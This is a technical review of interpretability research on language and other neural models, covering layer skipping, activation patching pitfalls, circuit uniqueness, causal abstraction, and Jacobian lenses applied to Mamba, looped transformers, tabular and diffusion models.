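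A model that tolerates the loss of any single layer may still lose much of its accuracy when several are removed. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens. LLaDA kept 94% of its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when no two skipped layers were adjacent, but only 40% when adjacent layers could be skipped. The layers it could most easily do without were mostly in the first 40 to 60% of the network.

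That differs from most models that predict the next token, where late layers seem the most dispensable. But the training objective can't be the whole explanation. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) studied protein models and found that skipping late layers had little effect on later computation in most of them, whatever their objective. In ESM3, though, the weakest effects came mainly from skipping the earliest layers.

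### Whether later layers are wasted

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at what a skipped layer does to the layers after it. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems from GSM8K, skipped layer $s$, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $\ell$ changed. If $\Delta_\ell$ is what the layer normally adds to the residual stream and $\bar\Delta_\ell$ is what it adds after the skip, the relative change is

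$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_\ell - \bar\Delta_\ell\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_\ell\rVert}.$$

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, skipping one in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. The researchers conclude that the second half refines the next-token prediction and doesn't compute intermediate results for later use.

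Part of this pattern may arise because the residual stream grows longer with depth and each layer normalises the stream before using it. A contribution of length 1 makes up about a tenth of a stream of length 10 but only a hundredth of one of length 100, so removing it late in the network changes the next layer's input less. This wouldn't by itself explain the sharp change they found at the middle of the network.

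They also tested whether harder problems use more layers. The average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on future tokens, did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions, though there were only 20 examples per level. In another test, linear maps between Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters worked best between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar computations over more layers.

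Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the point where a model changes from building features to refining its prediction, and report that it stays at a similar fraction of the total depth as models grow. Neither harder tasks nor training a model to write out long chains of reasoning increased it.

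The fraction depends heavily on how they measure it. For the 32-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K, it is 73% if they place the change where layers start to strengthen what is already in the stream, and 94% if they place it where the logit lens's top five tokens overlap enough with those of the final output. By a third measure, one small model had an effective depth of layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so small effects of problem difficulty could easily go unnoticed.

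Curth and colleagues found some of those effects with a more controlled task. Their stories required between two and ten steps, and every answer was a single token, which avoided averaging over a long answer. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the answers to easy stories appeared in the logit lens several layers before those to hard ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Patching showed that models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when a story required more steps. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited, and found a clearer effect after training models on the task.

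Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, argue that much of the apparent redundancy of layers comes from the choice of test. They removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same multiple-choice questions in different ways. Only the earliest layers mattered much when they compared the probabilities of the listed answers, but removing middle and late layers also did substantial damage when the model had to generate its answer. Removing certain single layers from Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, greatly reduced accuracy on GSM8K, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points.

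This is compatible with the view that late layers only refine the next token, because small errors accumulate in generated text. If removing a layer leaves each token with a 99% chance of being acceptable, a 200-token solution has only a 13% chance of containing no error. Layer 35 is also the last layer of Qwen3-8B, so removing it is likely to harm performance on any task. The results therefore show that late layers are necessary, but not that they do the reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar gap between generative reasoning and other abilities in models with layers removed.

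### Running layers twice

If middle layers make small improvements to a shared representation, running some of them again might help. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) repeated blocks of layers in Qwen3-8B without retraining. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on a selection of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy collapsed when a block spanning layer 6, where the activations change abruptly, was repeated or skipped.

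*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) instead repeated layers where activations were unusually large. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 60.0% to 70.0%, and Qwen3-14B's from 65.8% to 73.3%. The competition has 30 problems, so these gains amount to two or three more solved.

*CircuitProbe* (2026) reports the opposite for larger models. Duplicating layers helped models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, by 0.4 to 10%, but harmed those with 7 billion or more. The papers chose layers by different rules and tested different tasks, which may explain the conflict. Chance may also contribute, since the best of many possible blocks will often look helpful on a few hundred questions. Training matters too, as *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating middle blocks consistently helped models that had gained layers during training.

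### How interventions mislead

Ablation can miss a component that matters if another one can do the same job. Chen and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to" with the name that appeared only once. They studied three connections that link the input, the first MLP, an attention head in layer 10 and the output. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so removing two connections pushed the model towards the wrong name as well as deleting information.

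Which components patching finds depends on its direction. If either of two components is enough for the right answer, damaging one in the clean run changes nothing, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back. If both are necessary, damaging either one makes the answer wrong, and restoring only one does not correct it. Patching in both directions helps to distinguish these cases.

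Redundant components may all be active normally, but some become active only after others are damaged, which is called self-repair. In GPT-2, certain attention heads copy the correct name to the output. When researchers delete these heads, backup heads that normally do little take over. Suppose a head contributes 3 to the logit difference, but deleting it lowers the difference by only 1 because later heads make up the other 2. Ablation then understates the head's normal contribution by two thirds. Path patching can recover the full contribution of 3 by changing only the direct route from the head to the output, so that later heads never receive the damaged signal.

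A patch can also create a state that the model never produces by itself. The risk is greatest when researchers patch one direction instead of a whole activation. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 for one prompt and 1 for another, the second coordinate is always 0, and later layers read only the second. The first coordinate therefore has no effect on the output. Now patch the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ from the second prompt into the first:

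$$(-1, 0) + \bigl[v^\top (2, 0)\bigr]\, v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The model does not use the difference between the prompts, but this result makes it look as if the model uses $v$ to tell them apart. Patching the entire activation would have given $(1, 0)$ and no effect, so comparing the two patches exposes the problem here.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion in 2024. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention that changes directions later layers ignore isn't necessarily misleading, because a genuine representation may lie partly along those directions.

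In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch can change which experts run in later layers. If a router scores two experts at 2.1 and 2.0 and runs only the higher-scoring one, an earlier patch that lowers the first score by 0.2 makes it run the other expert. The measured effect then combines the effect of the patched information with the effect of switching experts. To separate them, a researcher can repeat the patch with the original routing held fixed. Neither result is automatically correct, because switching experts may be part of how the model normally responds to that information. Attribution patching misses the switch because it estimates effects from an infinitesimally small change, which doesn't alter the router's choice.

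### Many circuits for one task

Researchers often combine such interventions to find a circuit, a small set of connections that can carry out a task. Chen and colleagues tested whether such a circuit is unique. Under their strict definition, a circuit has to work with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit in GPT-2, they searched for another while penalising reuse of the first one's connections.

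For indirect object identification, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both scored 100%. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Eight other tasks gave similar results, with overlaps of 5 to 11%. The circuits also depended on details that should be irrelevant. Attribution patching selected different connections when only the names in the sentences changed, and ACDC, which tests connections one by one, gave different circuits when it went through the heads in a different order.

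Chen and colleagues infer that tasks have no single privileged mechanism. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a large network contains so many possible circuits that some are bound to produce nearly the same output. They think the circuits researchers find are still meaningful, but that each is one of many.

Their data also contain evidence for a common core. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 connections, half the number observed. Eleven connections appeared in all 20 circuits for the task, which would practically never happen by chance. Those 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy, and three of them alone gave 86.7%. Removing those three from circuits the search had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. When the search couldn't use the three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

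Chen and colleagues reply that the three are not needed once they split the task by word order. Searches on sentences with only one word order found good circuits without them. But when the order is fixed, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can succeed by copying the name in that position without detecting which name was repeated. These circuits may therefore be solving an easier task.

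The overlap also depends on how much of the model's behaviour the circuits have to reproduce. With a method called Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Some of the variety therefore comes from the looser requirement.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also start from a proposed algorithm and look for its variables in the network. For indirect object identification, the variable might be which of the two names is repeated. They train an invertible map $\phi$ that turns an activation into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. They exchange those coordinates between two prompts, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and check whether the model gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same exchange. Under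 causal abstraction, the theory behind this test, a match on all such exchanges is evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every network that meets the paper's assumptions matches every algorithm for its task, so passing the test is uninformative. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always give different activations, that some activation at each layer produces each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Because the inputs can then be identified from their activations, the map can work like a lookup table that returns an activation for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

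Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and reached 100% agreement with an algorithm for indirect object identification, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to full agreement only on the trained model. This fits with the trained model representing the variable linearly, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps for this reason.

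*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a reply from 2025, accepts the proof but argues that a good explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child who can compare relations between shapes and faces has learned the general algorithm, it should also work for arrows. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this standard, since their maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. The reply also stresses how hard the maps were to learn, but in the experiment it cites, this was true of only one of the three algorithms, and maps for the other two worked almost perfectly.

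Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* shows that a linear map can connect a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. The map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates.

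A more plausible algorithm can fail in the same way. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens, and researchers using the same kind of map found an apparent "carry" variable in Llama-3.1-8B. Exchanging it between prompts changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so they seem to contribute little to its addition. The deletion test isn't conclusive either, because later layers might have compensated.

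## How the methods fare on recurrent, looped and other architectures

Methods that need only activations or gradients will usually run on a recurrent network, a looped transformer or a model that classifies the rows of a table. It is harder to establish whether their results mean the same thing there as on an ordinary transformer.

### Early tests on Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three methods to the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV and compared the results with those for transformers of similar size.

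One study built steering vectors by averaging residual activations over answers that showed some behaviour, such as survival instinct, and subtracting the average over answers that didn't. Adding multiples of these vectors to the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in a transformer pretrained on the same dataset. Sycophancy hardly changed in either model.

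They also steered the recurrent state. To make RWKV tell a story in French, they had to add a vector to the state only once, just before the response, because the state carries the change forward. Steering the state and the stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. In the earliest layers of Mamba, the lenses mostly showed the input token. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so an activation that has barely changed decodes to the input token.

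To test the third method, probing for knowledge, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice", where the models answered correctly, still recovered the right answers from the "Bob" prompts. On harder questions, the probes scored above 0.7, where chance is 0.5.

These were fairly weak tests of generality, because Mamba and RWKV have residual streams much like a transformer's, and both the tuned lens and the probes took their input from the stream. Neither method could show whether the recurrent state held anything that the stream didn't.

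Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the Mamba block in more detail in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They studied a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers on a version of the name-completion task with three names, two of which recur. Patching each layer's input suggested that layers 0 and 39 were important. They then patched the parts of every layer that move information between tokens, and restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layer 39, but only 18% included layer 0, which suggests that layer 0 works mostly on each token separately.

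A Mamba layer moves information between tokens in two ways, through a short convolution and then through the recurrent state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's inputs separately for each relative position and found that layer 39 shifts every name one position forward before it reaches the state. For each name, they averaged the state's input at the position after it. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the new name outscore the old one more than 95% of the time.

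The researchers don't know why the model shifts the names to another position. Anyone who edited the state's input at the name's own position would presumably have seen little effect and might have concluded that layer 39 doesn't use names. Patching whole layers, which works on almost any network, was enough to identify layer 39, but finding the shift took an experiment designed around Mamba's convolution.

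### A Jacobian lens for the recurrent state

In September 2026, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* applied the Jacobian lens to three generations of Mamba, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers fitted one set of lenses, $J^h$, to residual activations $h$ and another, $J^s$, to recurrent states $s$, flattened into lists of numbers. Both kinds of lens produce a vector in the coordinates of the final layer, so their results can be added:

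$$r = \frac{J^h h}{\lVert J^h h\rVert} + \frac{J^s s}{\lVert J^s s\rVert}.$$

The model's readout then turns $r$ into scores for words. Dividing by the lengths prevents either part from swamping the other.

The tests used Anthropic's six sets of prompts with unstated intermediate concepts and again scored each concept's best rank at any layer, from 0 (never in the top 100) to 1 (always first somewhere). As a control, the researchers shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the state lens. These are the results for Mamba-2:

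| Task | Stream, tuned lens | Stream, Jacobian lens | State, Jacobian lens | Stream and state | Stream and shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Translation | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Order of operations | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Rhymes | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| Associations | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
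| Misspelled words | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |

The state lens beat the stream's Jacobian lens on all six tasks, with a large gap on order of operations (0.795 against 0.460). Part of that gap arises because the Jacobian lens reads the stream poorly on this task. On the same activations, the tuned lens scored 0.666 and the plain logit lens scored 0.647, so the state lens's lead shrinks from 0.335 to 0.129 when compared with the best stream lens. The state lens still led on every task, whichever lens the researchers used for the stream.

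Combining the two readings beat either one alone on five tasks. This result should be treated with some caution, because in the shuffled control, adding a scrambled state to the stream also beat the stream alone on four of the six tasks. On rhymes, the real state did only slightly better than the scrambled one (0.114 against 0.092). On order of operations the difference was large (0.807 against 0.515), so the state must have contributed information on that task.

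The other models gave broadly similar results. A simple sum of the two readings beat the stream's Jacobian lens on all six tasks for Mamba-1 and on five of the six for each of two versions of Mamba-3. The state reading alone beat that lens on four or five tasks, although this count uses the better of two state lenses for each task.

### Following a concept from token to token

The state lens can also show a concept at tokens where it has disappeared from the stream. One prompt was about what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. At layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

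The question depends on the state of Washington, not the city, so "Seattle" may be only a lasting association with the landmark, even though it looks like a memory that the model uses to answer. A prompt involving the month whose birthstone is the emerald showed the opposite pattern. The model answered correctly, and "May" appeared in the stream near the end but never entered the state lens's top 100.

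The researchers used word lists for a test that doesn't depend on choosing good examples. They ran 80-word lists through each model and counted how many earlier words appeared in a lens's top five at some layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens recovered an average of 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3. A lens on the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size, recovered 2.1.

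These counts depend heavily on how many layers have a fitted lens. With lenses on only some of its layers, Mamba-1 scored 0.3 instead of 7.5. Mamba-2 scored 3.1 with lenses on 23 layers and 6.7 with lenses on all 63. The steady trend across Mamba generations in the partial figures disappeared when the researchers used equal coverage. The researchers did not ask the models to recall the words, so the counts measure what the lens can recover rather than the models' memory.

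### Better reading without reliable control

If the state lens finds the concepts that Mamba uses, changing those concepts should change Mamba's answers. The researchers first tried the coordinate swap from the spider experiment, but this can move an activation towards the old concept instead of the new one. For example, if an activation has a coordinate of 1 along the old concept and 3 along the new one, the swap changes them to 3 and 1.

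They therefore proposed a "sign-guarded" edit that always pushes from the old concept towards the new one. If $a$ and $b$ are the old and new directions, each of length 1, the edit is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lvert a^\top x\rvert\,(b - a).$$

In the example, with perpendicular directions, this gives 0 and 4.

The table compares the edits on two tasks. In the naming task, the model is asked for something, such as a country, and is about to answer Canada. The edit succeeds if a chosen alternative, such as Brazil, enters the top five next tokens. In the two-step task, the model has to give the answer that follows from the new concept. For example, if the edit changes Einstein to Newton and the question asks for a first name, the model has to answer "Isaac".

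| Model and place edited | Naming, swap | Naming, guarded | Two-step, swap | Two-step, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, state | 0.3% | 77% | 1 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-2, state and stream | 34% | 99% | 7 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, state | 1% | 91% | 1 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, state and stream | 28% | 93% | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Pythia, stream | 61% | 75% | 5 of 90 | 2 of 90 |

The guarded edit gave the researchers strong control over what the models named but very little over what they concluded. The models often just wrote the new concept, such as "Newton". On Mamba-3, editing the stream as well as the state removed the only clear success on the two-step task, even though combining the two had improved reading.

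Recurrence probably did not cause the low two-step scores, since Pythia did no better. All these models are weak at the task even without an edit. Mamba-2 answered 25 of the 90 original questions correctly, Mamba-3 answered 27 and Pythia 19.

Even the success on naming depends partly on the size of the edit. When the researchers limited the guarded edit of Mamba-2's state to a small fixed size, the target's rank improved in 332 of 335 trials but reached the top five in only 49. Reversing the edit never succeeded, and neither did edits in random directions, so the direction is meaningful. But even if a large edit in that direction produces the word, this doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to choose it.

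A deletion test gives more reason for doubt. In each of the middle 33 layers of Mamba-2, the researchers removed up to ten of the lens directions that best described the state. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. When they removed the corresponding directions from the stream instead, only 22 stayed correct. The state's readable content may be redundant, or the model may use it for something other than these answers.

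### Unrolling a looped transformer

A companion study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), examined two looped models. Ouro applies its 48 layers four times. Huginn has two ordinary layers, then a core of four layers that it applies many times (16 in these experiments), then two more ordinary layers.

To fit a lens, Wang and Reid "unroll" the model and treat every application of a layer as a layer of its own. Layer $i$ in loop $k$ of Ouro, with both numbers counted from zero, becomes virtual layer

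$$v = 48k + i,$$

so Ouro has a depth of 192 and Huginn, with its outer layers, a depth of 68. Ordinary software can then compute the derivatives through the whole sequence. This changes only the bookkeeping, so the Jacobians are exact.

The standard lens, which targets the final layer, showed only punctuation in the first three loops of Ouro. Wang and Reid then fitted a separate lens for each loop, targeting the end of that loop. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, these lenses showed "Italy" from the second loop onwards. The earlier loops held information that the standard lens couldn't translate across a loop boundary.

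They confirmed this by using an average Jacobian to translate activations from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3. The activations at both points contained the concept "Italy", but the translation did not preserve it. Distance alone can't explain the failure, because a translation across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, did preserve the concept.

The likely cause is Ouro's training, which applies the readout at the end of every loop. Each loop must end with activations that decode into the next word, and the following loop converts them back into its own internal form. An average derivative can't capture this conversion. Wang and Reid say the content is destroyed at the boundary and derived again afterwards. That can be true of the "Italy" direction, but loop 3 receives only what loop 2 passes on, so the information needed to derive "Italy" again must cross the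 boundary in some form.

This conversion also weakens edits. Swapping a concept in loops 2 to 4 redirected the answer in 38% of trials, close to the 42% for Qwen, but swapping it only in loop 2 redirected 21%. In the failed trials, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of loop 2, then fell to rank 44 by loop 4 as the original answer returned to first place.

Deletion was even more misleading. Removing one concept's direction in loop 2 left all 42 correct answers intact, which would wrongly suggest that loop 2 is unimportant for them, since removing ten directions there left only six intact.

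In Huginn, a lens works only for about two recurrences before the one it targets. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at recurrence 4 showed "Tokyo" at recurrences 2 and 3, one aimed at recurrence 8 showed it at recurrence 7, and one aimed at recurrence 12 showed it at recurrences 10 and 11. Together, these results suggest that Huginn computes the answer early and then stores it.

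But Huginn also feeds the encoded prompt back into the core at every recurrence. When Wang and Reid cut off this input from recurrence 8 onwards, the answer's median rank worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence and then to about chance. When they replaced it with a different encoded prompt, the final answer matched the new prompt in all 30 configurations, even when they made the change at recurrence 12. Huginn therefore seems to keep recomputing the answer instead of storing it, although the lens readings alone are consistent with both explanations.

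Huginn also showed the gap between naming and reasoning. Swaps made it name the new concept in 98% of trials, but when it had to answer questions about a concept, they redirected its answers in only 13%. Without edits, it answered just 44% of those questions correctly, which limits what any edit could achieve.

Lenses fitted independently for different recurrences of Huginn were almost identical when compared at the same distance from their targets (cosine similarity 0.9991). A researcher could therefore take advantage of the repetition by fitting the lenses for one recurrence and reusing them for the others.

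### Errors that raise no warning

Several mistakes in recording a looped model produce plausible numbers and no error message. Ordinary recording software stores one activation per layer, so each iteration overwrites the last and only the final one remains. Wang and Reid describe three further problems:

- Huginn's code runs some recurrences without tracking gradients. If the user requests the number of recurrences in the usual way, all of them run like this, and every Jacobian through the loop is exactly zero.
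- Huginn starts each run from a random state, so two runs on the same prompt are different computations unless the user fixes the random seed.
- Gradient checkpointing saves memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass. The recomputation triggers the recording code again, which then assigns activations to the wrong iterations.

Their checks are simple enough to use on any new architecture. They confirm that each iteration gives different activations, that the Jacobian is nonzero at every recurrence, that repeated runs give bit-identical results, and that the last recorded activation reproduces the model's output.

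A correctly fitted lens can still create a false trend. Wang and Reid first used targets at only four recurrences for their Huginn lenses, and the number of readable concepts seemed to grow with depth because the later layers were closer to their targets. When they put a target at the end of every recurrence, the number stayed roughly level through the middle of the network.

A Jacobian lens averages over many prompts, so it can show a concept that has no effect in the current prompt if the same direction usually affects the output. Wang and Reid's further claim that the lens cannot show content that isn't currently influencing the next word therefore goes too far.

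### Models for tables and diffusion models

Tabular foundation models take a table in which only some rows are labelled and predict the missing labels without further training. They have no vocabulary and usually no equivalent of word order, but most are transformers, so researchers can apply layer-by-layer methods if they replace the readout.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six of these models on 49 two-class datasets. In four of the models, CKA showed blocks of layers with very similar representations. Skipping an early layer did the most damage and skipping a middle or late one did little, much as in language models. But swapping layers did more damage than in language models, and the last layer mattered less.

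Removing the early layers hurt TabICL and LimiX-2M less than the other models. Both process the table more thoroughly before it reaches the main stack of layers. This suggests that early layers matter because they turn the input into a form the rest of the network can use, and that they matter less when another component has already done so.

When Rezaei Balef and colleagues applied the models' own decoders to intermediate layers, as in the logit lens, accuracy often stayed low and then jumped. Decoders trained separately for each layer achieved high accuracy at much earlier layers. This suggests that most of the information needed for the prediction is available early.

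Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Depth*, seem to have found the opposite. On 38 datasets, they fitted one linear classifier to the last layer and applied it unchanged to every earlier layer. They then measured how far each layer moved the predicted probability of the right class relative to the others. The final third of the layers accounted for 84.4% of the movement in TabICLv2, 61.1% in EXAONE-Tabular and 51.5% in TabPFN-3, compared with 33% if all layers had contributed equally.

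The two results are compatible. A fixed classifier shows when information takes the form the last layer uses, while a separately trained decoder shows when it becomes recoverable. The trained decoders may also perform some of the later layers' computation. The logit and tuned lenses differ in the same way on language models. A claim that a model "decides late" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of readout was used.

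Diffusion models need larger changes to the procedure. They start from noise or masked text and improve the whole output over many steps, so an activation depends on the step as well as the layer and position. Barez and colleagues point out that many methods measure behaviour by the next predicted token, whereas a diffusion language model generates several tokens at once, in different positions.

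Methods that don't depend on a next token are easier to apply to diffusion models. Researchers have skipped layers in the diffusion language model LLaDA, and Murphy and Brostow steered the diffusion image generator SDXL. Activation patching would work too, but it would need a different metric from the usual logit difference, such as the score of a chosen word at one masked position and one diffusion step. Barez and colleagues consider the mechanistic understanding of diffusion models still lacking.

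### The case for general methods

The most practical reason to use architecture-neutral methods is that architectures keep changing. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso analysed the convolution to explain one layer of one small Mamba model on one task. The newer Nemotron-3.5 combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and a mixture of experts, so a specialised analysis would need tools for all three and a way to join their results. Patching, probes and lenses provide at least a common starting point.

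General methods also allow comparisons between architectures, because they apply the same measure to each. Wang and colleagues asked whether Mamba and Pythia learn similar features, and Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers make better embeddings than final ones in both. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed about half of Mamba's layers with little loss of accuracy and found the same robustness in GPT-2. Nobody could have predicted the Mamba result from an account of attention heads, because Mamba has none.

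Such agreement also suggests that a finding isn't specific to one design. If models that handle text and models that handle tables both depend heavily on their early layers, the reason probably isn't specific to language.

A result can recur across architectures because of a flaw in the method rather than a fact about networks. Wang and Reid found that average Jacobians become less informative with distance in Qwen, Ouro and Huginn. The three results agree because each measurement averages derivatives that increasingly cancel. Agreement between a lens and a patching experiment on two architectures would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between two lenses.

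The effect of architecture is also hard to isolate because the Mamba, Pythia and Nemotron models differ in size, training data and skill, as do Ouro and Huginn. For example, Mamba-3 named a concept inserted into its state in 49 of 101 trials, while Mamba-1 did so in none of 99 and Mamba-2 in only four. All three are state-space models, so having a recurrent state can't explain the difference.

### The case for specialised methods

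The strongest objection to general methods is that they make it easy to look only at familiar parts of a model. Every modern language model has a residual stream, so a probe or lens on the stream will always produce a result. On Mamba-2, readings from the stream were worse than readings from the state on all six tasks, and a researcher who had read only the stream could not have known this from the result. The Nemotron results show that reading the state as well may not be enough. The researchers read Nemotron's stream and recurrent states but not its attention cache, and on the stream the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in only one of the six tasks.

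Specialised analysis also gives better explanations. A general method can show that layer 39 matters, but an engineer who wants to predict when the model will fail needs to know that the convolution shifts information about names one position later. Attribution also benefits from specialisation, since MambaLRP needed rules made for Mamba's components.

Specialised methods also have drawbacks. Their results soon become outdated, and some describe accidents of how a particular model was trained. In the model that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied, the convolution could in principle draw on the token three places back, but that part of the convolution was always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.

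The two kinds of method suit different stages of an investigation. Patching whole layers takes little compute and narrows the search, as it did for layer 39. Researchers then have to examine the components inside the layer, and the experiment they need depends on what those components are.

### Does the instrument transfer, or only its definition?

Every study defines the Jacobian lens as an average derivative of later activations with respect to an earlier vector, but researchers had to adapt almost everything else to each architecture. For Mamba, they had to include the recurrent state as well as the residual stream, and decide whether to count effects that pass through later states. Mamba-3 rotates its state from token to token, so they also had to express each state in a matching coordinate frame before averaging. They moved the target from the last layer to the end of each loop for Ouro,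 and to the end of each recurrence for Huginn.

The controls also differed between architectures. Shuffling the state's coordinates is a sensible control for a state lens, but someone would have to design an equivalent for a transformer's cache. Cutting off the repeated input was essential for Huginn but is impossible for Ouro, which has no such input. A researcher who had ported the software without adapting the controls would have wrongly reported that Ouro's early loops contain punctuation and that Huginn stores its answers.

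Barez and colleagues note that circuit analysis began with convolutional image networks, but that the later tools for residual streams, MLPs and attention don't transfer directly back to them. Researchers kept the idea of a small subnetwork that performs a task, but had to develop new procedures for finding one.

The term "architecture-neutral" describes what a method requires and doesn't guarantee that it is valid on a new network. Researchers could start validating a lens with prompts whose intermediate concepts are known, a scrambled version of each source of activations, and an edit that should change the answer. These tests should cover every place where the network can carry information forward. A lens that fails them on a new architecture may still be useful with a different source or target, as the lenses for Ouro were.

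Controlled training would help separate the effects of design from those of data and scale. In a small example, Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained three tabular models on the same kind of synthetic data: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that applied a single layer six times. The looped model performed almost as well as the six-layer model with about 20% of its parameters, while the single-layer model did clearly worse. Because the models differed in little else, this comparison supports a claim about looping that the comparison of Ouro with Huginn can't.
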